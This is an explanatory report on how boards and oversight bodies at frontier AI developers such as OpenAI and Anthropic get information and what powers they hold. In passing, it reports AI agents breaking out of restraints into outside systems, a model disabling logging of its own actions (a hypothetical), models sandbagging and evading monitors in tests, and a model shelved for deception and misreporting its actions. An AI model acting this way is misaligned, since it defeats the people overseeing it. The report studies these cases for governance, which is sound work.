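# Board oversight of frontier AI developers and directors' access to information

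## Why does a board know mainly what managers tell it?

A board of directors is ultimately responsible for a corporation's conduct. Shareholders usually elect the directors, who choose a chief executive to run the company from day to day with the other executives (together, the management). Every large company has a similar arrangement, but boards have an unusually heavy responsibility at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes the board as the only body that oversees senior management's decisions, and predicts that managers without a board would chase short-term performance and ignore risks. Some of those risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, would fall on people who are neither shareholders nor customers.

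A board can act only on what it knows, and most of what it knows comes from the managers whose work it checks.

### Boards and their powers

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, like many large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a corporation's board either manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, describes the board's duty as managing the corporation or overseeing its management. At a large company, the board's work is nearly all oversight. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes principles of corporate governance with the G20, lists a board's usual tasks as guiding strategy, reviewing budgets and large investments, overseeing how risk is handled, and choosing the chief executive and replacing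 them when necessary.

The United States uses the one-tier board, a single body that both directs the company and monitors its managers. The chief executive normally sits on it alongside outside directors who have other jobs. In a two-tier system, a management board of executives runs the company and a separate supervisory board monitors it. No one may sit on both boards. Germany is the standard example. The OECD's *The board of directors*, a chapter in a survey of 52 jurisdictions, counts 24 that favour one tier, 7 that favour two, 18 that allow either and 3 with hybrids. China left the two-tier group for its listed companies when a 2023 revision of its company law replaced the supervisory board with an audit committee of the board.

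Boards do much of their work in committees. A safety committee is a committee of directors charged with overseeing the safety and security of the developer's models, but outsiders can learn little about its power from its name. Under the Delaware Code, a board may give a committee nearly all of its own powers, except over the bylaws and matters that must go to the shareholders, or it may ask the committee only for advice. Only directors can sit on a board committee, so a panel of employees that reviews models before release is part of management, whatever its title. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three of the 12 companies it scored. At most of the companies it scored, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead with a model.

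A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers but has no vote and is not a director. Large investors often negotiate the right to appoint one. How much the observer sees depends on the contract, and boards commonly ask observers to leave when the lawyers speak.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations. Such a company seeks profit, but its charter names a public benefit, and Delaware law requires its directors to balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company materially affects. The company must also report to its shareholders on the benefit at least every two years. These rules change what directors must consider but do little to improve their access to information. The report goes to shareholders, and public benefit status does not itself give directors access to records such as test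 logs.

People use "oversight" to mean at least four different powers. The weakest is the power to advise, since management can ignore advice. A consent right lets its holder block listed kinds of decisions, such as the release of a model, but not order a different decision. The power to appoint and dismiss determines who manages the company, but not what they do each day. Directive power is the power to order management to do something or to stop. A Delaware board can use all four by majority vote, but a single director who is outvoted can only advise. Other bodies have only some of these powers. A German supervisory board can dismiss managers and withhold consent but cannot instruct them, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board, elects directors.

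Each power also needs its own kind of information. A consent right applies only when management brings a proposal, so a body that must approve releases will hear about releases, but perhaps not about a model that has been in use inside the company for two months. To decide on a dismissal, a board needs to know how someone has behaved over time. Directive power has no trigger. The board can halt a training run at any time, but it needs someone to tell it that there is a reason to. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of both information and power. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping it can still change the outcome. The paper notes that outside evaluators can currently examine systems and give warnings but cannot stop the action. A one-tier board has the opposite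 problem, because it can stop almost anything but sees little of what it could stop.

### Where a board gets its facts

Directors have six sources to draw on, and management has a hand on most of them.

Most of what a board knows comes from the papers and presentations that executives prepare for each meeting. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes this as a principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives do the risky work, report on it, and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. In the United States, the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so directors can depend on these reports with little legal risk.

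The records behind managers' reports include test logs, incident tickets, emails and minutes. They exist whether or not anyone mentions them, but a director must know that a record exists before asking for it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort the information an auditor might examine into four layers, which are also useful for directors. Structural information covers organisation charts and safety policies. Procedural information covers internal reports and descriptions of controls. Operational information covers incident records and interviews with staff, and technical information covers the evaluations, logs and code themselves. A board paper is at best a procedural document about operational and technical information. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that access to technical material improves assurance but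 also increases the risk that secrets leak.

A director can also talk to staff. The engineer who ran a test can quickly explain what a presentation to the board leaves out, if the director knows whom to call and the engineer feels free to answer. Executives often arrange these conversations and sometimes sit in on them.

Internal audit is a unit that tests the company's controls and reports to the board as well as to management. Schuett distinguishes the chief risk officer, the executive who reports how large the risks are, from the head of internal audit, who tells the board how far to trust those reports. He found no sign in public information up to 2024 that any frontier AI developer had an internal audit unit. He also cautions that executives find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent of them on paper, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

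Outside evaluators can find problems in a developer's systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But the developer usually commissions the work and decides what the evaluators can access, and Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that outside assurance extends beyond particular capabilities and safeguards to how the company governs itself.

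Whistleblowers bypass the chain of command. The OECD wants the audit committee, or a similar body, to offer employees a confidential contact point. Schuett suggests internal audit for this role, since it is independent enough of management for employees to trust it and close enough to the company to keep sensitive information inside. In both cases, the board depends on employees risking their careers to report problems, so whistleblowing is a poor source of routine information.

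Boards can also receive too much information. Auditing researchers whom Schuett cites write of "assurance fatigue" among boards that receive uncoordinated reports from many reviewers. Someone has to filter what reaches directors, and at present management does most of the filtering.

### Why the gap is wide at a frontier AI developer

This could describe the board of any company, but several things make the problem worse at one that trains frontier models, starting with directors' limited time.

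In Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* (2024), directors of private companies reported spending an average of 148 hours a year on board work, and directors of public companies 242. *Surveys & Benchmarking*, from NACD, the American association of corporate directors, puts the figure for independent directors above 300 hours, up from under 250 a decade earlier. These are directors' own estimates, and neither survey singles out AI companies. Gomez and colleagues, using 2024 figures from the research group Epoch AI, put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. On the survey figures, a director spends about 45 to 90 hours on board work in that time, and those hours must also cover the accounts, executive pay, lawsuits and fundraising.

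Directors spend some of their board time reading. Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* (2025) reports that the average board pack at the largest companies in its sample is 294 pages, that directors read at most 30 pages an hour, and that they spend three to four hours reading each pack. Board Intelligence earns its money from board papers, so it has an interest in the problem looking bad. By these figures, a director reads at most 120 of the 294 pages.

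Test results on AI models are also hard for anyone to interpret, let alone a part-time director, whereas a bank director who reads that bad loans have doubled knows roughly what has happened. Schuett notes that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably, that testing for all of them isn't feasible, and that a laboratory result may be a weak guide to what a model does in the world. If models learn to recognise a test and behave well while it lasts, the results are even less informative. A director who wants to know how far to trust a result has to ask an expert, and nearly all the experts with access to the model work for management.

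Gomez and colleagues rate assurance about a model's behaviour as the quickest to go out of date, because models and the techniques for attacking them keep changing, while findings about who decides and who must escalate a problem stay accurate much longer. A board that meets quarterly may well be reading about a model the company has already replaced. Between public releases, versions change more often than quarterly, sometimes within weeks.

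Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, is the hardest activity to see. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, and finds that this stage apparently has no governance. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how internal use differs from public use. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may have permission to change experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Staff adjust it continually, so there is no release date at which to schedule a review. Internal use also lacks the outside signals that a public product generates through complaints, press coverage, independent research and attention from rivals.

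Kwon and Casper are concerned with regulators and the public. Directors are better placed in one respect, because they sit inside the company and can ask for information. Directors of an ordinary company also learn a good deal from customers and newspapers, but those sources don't cover internal deployment, so directors have to ask managers about it and know what to ask for. Charnock and colleagues provide a usable list, also written chiefly for outsiders: how long models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors, and who has access. They also count a model as internally deployed when the public can buy it, as long as it does privileged work inside the company, such as building its own successor. That definition is more useful for a board because approving a model for sale doesn't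 determine what it may do inside the company.

### From a test result to a board paper

In a hypothetical case that follows no particular developer's reporting procedure, an engineer is testing a new model that her colleagues already use to write training code. In 6 of 300 runs, the model turns off the logging of its own actions, then completes its task normally.

She first has to decide whether the result matters. Test environments often break, and six odd runs may be a bug. If she decides they are, the result goes no further than a file that nobody opens again. Schuett points out that the people who run tests during development are often the people building the model, who want to see it finished and may play down a bad result without noticing. In a real case, described by Rosenbacke and colleagues from a brief by a United Nations scientific panel, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised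 traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only through an audit in July. Between those months, AI agents in the company's training and test runs had compromised parts of its own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face.

Suppose she does report it. Her team lead reasonably asks for a repeat, which takes two weeks. Training continues in the meantime, so the repeat is run on a newer version of the model, and the problem appears in 2 of 300 runs. Because of the delay, her original finding now concerns a model that no longer exists, and the trend can fairly be described as "improving".

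Someone then grades the result by severity. It goes to the executives responsible for safety if the grade is serious, or into a tracker, where it can stay permanently, if the grade is minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they count classing incidents as minor among the earlier decisions that make the release inevitable. If the grade is in between, the safety team gives the result one line in the risk report it writes before release. That line gives the lower rate and names a mitigation, but omits the higher rate and the fact that employees were using the model the whole time.

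The chief executive reads a summary of that report and decides. At this point, the timing of what directors are told can do more damage than the wording. If the decision doesn't need the board's consent, directors learn of it after the fact, at their next scheduled meeting. If it does, they approve only the release, after internal use has already gone on for weeks.

The board paper is written last. Lawyers review it, knowing that a plaintiff may one day read it, and an executive shortens it. They leave one accurate sentence stating that testing found low rates of unwanted behaviour, which further training has reduced. To learn more, a director would have to think to ask what the rate was before, on which version, and what the model was doing inside the company in the meantime. The engineer is the person best able to answer, but she is not at the meeting. The board might still learn of the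 six runs if an internal auditor happened to sample the results that others had downgraded, or if the engineer had a director she could call.

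## What can the oversight bodies at frontier AI developers order, and what can they see?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a second body to the ordinary board of directors. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has wide powers over the company, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trust is separate from the company, but it can do little except choose directors. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have only an ordinary board.

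How well any of these powers would survive a dispute depends on whether it comes from a statute, the company's charter, a contract or a company policy. A statute binds a company whatever its directors want. Changing a charter (in Delaware, the certificate of incorporation) normally requires a vote of both the board and the shareholders. A contract lasts as long as its terms provide, and usually only the parties can enforce it. A policy is the weakest basis because the company can change it on its own.

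### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake in the Group at 26% after the conversion, slightly less than Microsoft's. The Foundation controls the Group despite this minority stake because it holds a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the Group's directors and the right to remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give those shares up.

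OpenAI's first plan would have ended this control. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, the company proposed a typical public benefit corporation and an entirely separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, pressed the company to change the plan. Both supervise charities, and Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. As a result, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and made the commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

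Under the memorandum, the Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, or create other shares that vote on directors. It also needs approval to issue more Class N shares, or to change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately hurts the Class N holder. These consent rights all protect the Foundation's control, and none covers a training run, a budget or the choice of chief executive. If the Foundation's board objected to one of those, it would have to persuade the Group's directors or replace them.

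It would be awkward for the Foundation's directors to replace the Group's directors, because they are mostly the same people. Seven of the eight Foundation directors whom OpenAI listed after the conversion, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance. The OpenAI Foundation later added David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, to both boards. Because of the overlap, most Foundation directors already receive the Group's board papers and don't have to ask for them. But the overlap gives them no source of facts beyond those papers, and if the Foundation's board voted on disciplining the Group's board, most of the directors voting would be judging their own conduct.

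Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is slightly overstated, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days. But his criticism still has force, because replacing the whole board is so drastic that directors will rarely do it, and the power to do so does not help with the ordinary decisions in which risks build up.

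The attorneys general also changed what the Group's directors may consider. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance several interests, but on safety and security issues the Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission and forbids them to weigh investors' financial interests. The memorandum does not define a safety and security issue. Delaying a model by a month for more tests, for example, affects both safety and revenue, so somebody has to classify the decision before the rule applies.

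### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board is the body that can stop a model. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its four members included Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to examine (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members (Fortune, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, 2024). A resolution of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024 gave the committee its present authority.

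The memorandum of October 2025 confirms that authority and adds to it. The committee oversees how the Foundation and every company it controls handle safety and security when developing and deploying models. It can require mitigation measures, up to and including halting a release, even when a model has stayed within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee also holds "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions relating to safety and security, and the Foundation and the Group must write that right into a contract.

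The committee has directive power over one subject and also a consent right. Few monitoring bodies have either. The committee is also somewhat independent of the people it might have to stop, because it belongs to the parent and the Group's board can't dissolve it.

It is less clear what the committee can order before a release. Halting a release is the most drastic measure the memorandum names, and "up to and including" could mean that the committee can go no further. It could also mean that a committee overseeing development can require any mitigation that development needs, including a pause in training. The approval right may well settle the matter, but its details are in a contract that OpenAI must give to California's attorney general and need not publish. The memorandum adds only that the right should match OpenAI's practice before the conversion.

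The difference would have mattered in the summer of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, resumed smaller work under stricter controls, and held back a large reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by earning rewards) until 28 August. No model from that run was awaiting release. If the committee had wanted a longer pause than the executives did, they would have been arguing about what counts as a mitigation measure.

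Several bodies could defend the committee's authority, but the committee itself is perhaps the least able to do so. The Foundation's board granted the authority by resolution and could presumably narrow it the same way, as long as it gave the attorney general advance notice of any material change. The memorandum is enforceable in the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it alone. But because its parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, a committee member whom management had ignored could complain to the attorney general's office but would have no claim of her own under it.

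That office also relies on others for information. Senior executives of the Group must be available to meet with it every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The memorandum sets no schedule for meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, whose members would know most about a dispute over a dangerous model.

### What reaches the committee

Kolter is a member of the Foundation's board but only an observer on the Group's, though his observer rights are unusually generous. He may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives everything regularly shared with that board, plus any additional information it receives on safety and security.

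However, that list covers only what management has already decided to give the board. If an incident appears in an engineer's log but in no board paper, this clause gives Kolter no right to see the log, because the Group's directors never received it either. As an observer, he also lacks the statutory right that directors have to inspect a company's records.

The clause requiring the Group to sign a services agreement with the Foundation looks more promising. The agreement must give the Foundation access to the Group's advanced research, models, related tools and employees, free of charge, so far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Group can't end the agreement without the Foundation's consent.

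Read broadly, this clause gives the Foundation the best information right of any oversight body at a frontier AI developer. It covers staff and models directly, and doesn't require that the board has seen the material first. If the Foundation's board wanted to rerun a test or interview the engineer who ran it, it could argue that overseeing safety is part of its mission. But the right belongs to the Foundation as a whole, so Kolter can't use it alone. The Foundation's board would have to invoke it for him, and most of its members also sit on the board of the company being examined. The agreement also refers to "services and resources", which suggests that its drafters were thinking of a charity that needs tools and support for its projects, so only a determined board could use the clause as a power of inspection.

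The committee gained a second member from outside the Group's board in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all evaluations of models. According to the Foundation's announcement, he has a vote on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the Group's, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards.

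Christiano's appointment came seven weeks before a deadline. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the Group's board within a year of the conversion, and Christiano is the second. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter ("NFP" is the memorandum's term for the nonprofit). If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano may not qualify. Under that stricter reading, one of the directors who now sit on both boards would have to leave the Group's.

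It's also uncertain what Christiano will receive. California's memorandum gives only the committee's chair the right to attend meetings and receive papers. The Foundation announced Christiano's observer seat without specifying which papers come with it. The Group may well send him everything it sends Kolter, but it could stop unless another agreement guarantees him those papers.

Christiano can at least interpret raw results without an executive to explain them, which few directors can do. His account of the danger also shows why it matters when the committee gets its information. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he stresses that these estimates are subjective. He fears that AI systems will soon do AI research, speeding up the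 development of their successors, and that training agents to earn as much reward as possible may lead them to undermine human control and hide the evidence. Both would happen inside a developer, so a committee that learned about a model only when somebody proposed to release it could be months late.

The committee currently learns most of what it knows through management. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee would "be briefed by company leadership on safety evaluations for major model releases", according to *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its risk thresholds, puts two more steps before the briefing. According to a summary by the commentator Alex Goryachev, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, or asks for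 a deeper investigation. Leadership then makes a decision, which the committee oversees. The committee has the final say, but it receives the evidence after the advisory group and leadership.

The staff who produce that evidence work for the executives whose release they might delay. If management merges, shrinks or reassigns a testing team, the committee's evidence changes even though its formal powers do not. California's attorney general must receive advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require notice of a change to the teams the committee relies on.

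Sometimes a developer's own staff don't know what its AI systems are doing. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) describes incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restraints and entered outside computer systems without the researchers' knowledge. In those incidents, directors would have needed more than a right to see everything the staff knew. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released that September, OpenAI acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra could underperform undetected when testers instructed it to, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI adds that these results come mostly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor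 overall.

The committee has said little publicly about any of this. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September 2026, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for his view of its approach to safety since then.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

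On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, does not mention the Safety and Security Committee.

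Three accounts fit these facts. The executives may have stopped the model before it reached the committee. They may have consulted the committee, which agreed with them. Or the committee may have insisted on stopping it and left the announcement to management. The first seems most likely, though this is a guess, because leadership decides first under the Preparedness Framework and an executive gave the explanation.

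If the guess is right, the episode is good evidence about OpenAI's executives but almost none about its committee, because a power to halt releases matters when management wants to go ahead, and here management apparently didn't. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but objects that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. An independent committee inside the company is supposed to partly answer that objection, and it would do so better if outsiders could find out whether the committee had met.

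The decision also leaves open what happens to the model inside OpenAI. Jain said that development must be safe whether a model stays in the company or goes to users, but that the bar for release to users is "extremely high". A model can therefore fall short of the bar for release and still be acceptable for internal work. OpenAI's management runs a check on internal use. Since the summer, Astra and similar models have had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use them.

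### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic uses a trust as an outside check on its directors. The company argues that public benefit status is not enough, because it leaves directors directly accountable only to shareholders. It wanted a body that would hold directors to the public benefit when their decisions would affect people far beyond the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. It is a "purpose trust" governed by Delaware law, which means the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The trust holds Class T shares, which carry no claim on profits but elect some of Anthropic's directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out a phased plan under which the trust would elect one of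 the five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Under the Delaware Code, the class of shares that elects a director also votes on removing that director without cause, so the trust can dismiss directors it has elected.

The trust can't give the company orders. It can't stop a training run or block a release, and only the board can dismiss the chief executive. When announcing a new trustee, Anthropic described the trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against releasing it. If the company released it anyway, they could replace their directors and hope the new ones would vote differently, but the model would probably be in use by then.

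The charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation. Advance notice is more useful than a report afterwards, but this right covers only actions by the board. It does not cover an executive's decision to let a new model write training code, or a worrying test result that no one has escalated. To learn about these, the trustees have to rely on what the company chooses to tell them or on the directors they elected, who have a statutory right to inspect its records.

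Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, describes how Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus divides control between the trust and the company's other owners. The public will buy Class A shares, which have ordinary votes and a claim on profits. The founders collectively control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on normal matters however many Class A shares the company issues. Employees hold Class E shares, which have no claim on profits and vote only on special matters. The trust's Class T directors are to make up a majority of the board, although one of those seats has more complicated terms.

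By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's original design already let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Such an override is a reasonable precaution against trustees who lose touch with the company or act recklessly. The problem is that the founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other senior executives, so some of the people the trust's directors oversee also hold a large share of the power to overrule the trust.

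The founders can't vote down a trustee without the employees, whose Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Someone who has given shares away has less to gain from a high share price, and so perhaps less reason to vote down a trustee who wants to slow the company. How much protection this offers would depend on whether staff would side with the trustees against the founders they work for.

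Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The worry about the trustees' expertise is fair, but good governance is much of what the trust can do. It mainly chooses directors, and a director who insists on seeing the records behind a risk report may do more for safety than a trustee who fully understands the report but can only advise.

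According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus is where the company presents "closing the loop", or using its AI systems to improve its AI systems, as its core business plan, and claims that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. The company is therefore staking its future on internal deployment. Anthropic's board can give orders about that work, but the trust would have to act through the directors it has elected, who would first have to find out what was happening.

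OpenAI's oversight body has more power and sees more than Anthropic's, but it is less independent. The OpenAI Foundation can replace the whole Group board, its committee can halt a release, and most of its directors read the same papers as the Group's directors. But the chief executive sits on both boards. Anthropic's trustees are freer to disagree because they don't sit on the board they elect and their shares pay them nothing. A trust with the Foundation's contractual access to models and staff would be stronger than either body is now, and it could remain just as independent.

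### Companies with only a board

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) have no trust or nonprofit above the board. Their boards have full power over management, but they must split their time between AI safety and other businesses, such as advertising, cloud computing or rockets. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Each is also his company's chief executive, so he can replace directors who try to overrule him. Alphabet's founders also hold most of its votes, but neither is its chief executive. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors are freer than those of the other three to disagree with management.

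### What developers promise in writing

Charters and contracts cover only part of a board's role. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify dangerous capabilities and what they will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by the research organisation SaferAI in December 2025, is the most detailed comparison. SaferAI's researchers scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper gives each framework a score on each criterion, with the passages behind the score and a suggested improvement.

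Overall scores were low, ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, the dimension that includes board oversight, was 20%. A company that adopted the best governance practices among its peers would have scored 75%. This 55-point gap was the widest of the four dimensions, so the median company could greatly improve its governance by copying commitments that other developers have already made. The same measure for risk analysis was only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

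Boards rely on risk executives and internal auditors for oversight, and companies scored worse on these roles. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, so their boards have no written promise that anyone independent of management will check what management reports. The researchers also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and many companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause in development.

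These scores measure promises, and the researchers warn that practice may exceed or fall short of them. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Some powers come from documents other than the framework. The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes from the Group's charter, and the committee's approval right comes from a contract. The scores also predate Christiano's appointment and Anthropic's prospectus, but neither changes the finding on internal audit.

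The table sets out the powers and information rights of each body, with the basis for them.

| Body | What it can order or block | What it has a right to see | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Appoints and removes the Group's directors; can block changes to the mission, a sale of the company and new shares that vote on directors | Research, models and staff that it reasonably needs for its mission | Charter (Class N shares); contract for access |
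| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safety measures, including halting a release; approves the Group's actions on safety and security | Briefings from management on major releases | Board resolution; contract; terms agreed with the attorneys general |
| Zico Kolter, as the committee's chair | Votes on the Foundation's board and the committee, not on the Group's board | All meetings of the Group's board and its committees; the board's regular papers and any further safety information it receives | Terms agreed with the attorneys general |
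| Paul Christiano, as an observer | Votes on the Foundation's board and the committee, not on the Group's board | A seat at the Group's board; OpenAI's announcement did not specify papers | Appointment by the Foundation |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors once fully phased in; can't instruct management or dismiss the chief executive | Advance notice of certain key board actions | Charter (Class T shares); trust agreement |
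| Anthropic's founders | Cast 50.1% of votes on normal matters; can overrule the trust together with employees | Whatever their jobs at the company give them | Charter (Class F share) |
| Boards of Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX | Can order management to do or stop anything lawful, by majority vote | Company records, through directors' inspection rights | Statute |

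## When have the directors of AI developers been left uninformed?

Directors can lack a fact because managers withheld it or because the managers didn't know it either. Directors can also know a fact and fail to act on it, which looks much the same to outsiders. These failures need different remedies. A duty to report does nothing if the people who must report don't know the fact themselves, and giving directors the right to see every record won't help if most of them don't want to look.

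There is evidence of all three at OpenAI. The evidence is fullest for the board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, because former directors described their dealings with him in interviews and then testified in *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI has published a detailed timeline of the 2026 incidents in which its AI agents broke into other companies' systems, but much less about what its directors were told.

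### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. Helen Toner, a director at the time, says that nobody told the board beforehand and that directors learned of the launch on Twitter. She said this in a May 2024 interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, and again in video testimony at a trial in May 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* quotes her testimony: "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things."

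A second director, Shivon Zilis, supports Toner's account. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not neutral, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But OpenAI's later chair, Bret Taylor, did not dispute the point when he responded to Toner's interview, which he could easily have done if the board had received a memo about the launch.

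Toner also says in the interview that Altman did not tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, the company's investment fund, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She says he also gave directors inaccurate information, on multiple occasions, about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked. The second claim matters more for safety oversight, but it is harder to assess because Toner gave no dates or details.

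Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. The Deployment Safety Board was a review panel, not a committee of directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the episode among the red flags that led directors to dismiss Altman. This case is harder to classify than the launch of ChatGPT because a partner carried out the deployment, so OpenAI's managers may have hidden it from the directors or may have learned of it late themselves.

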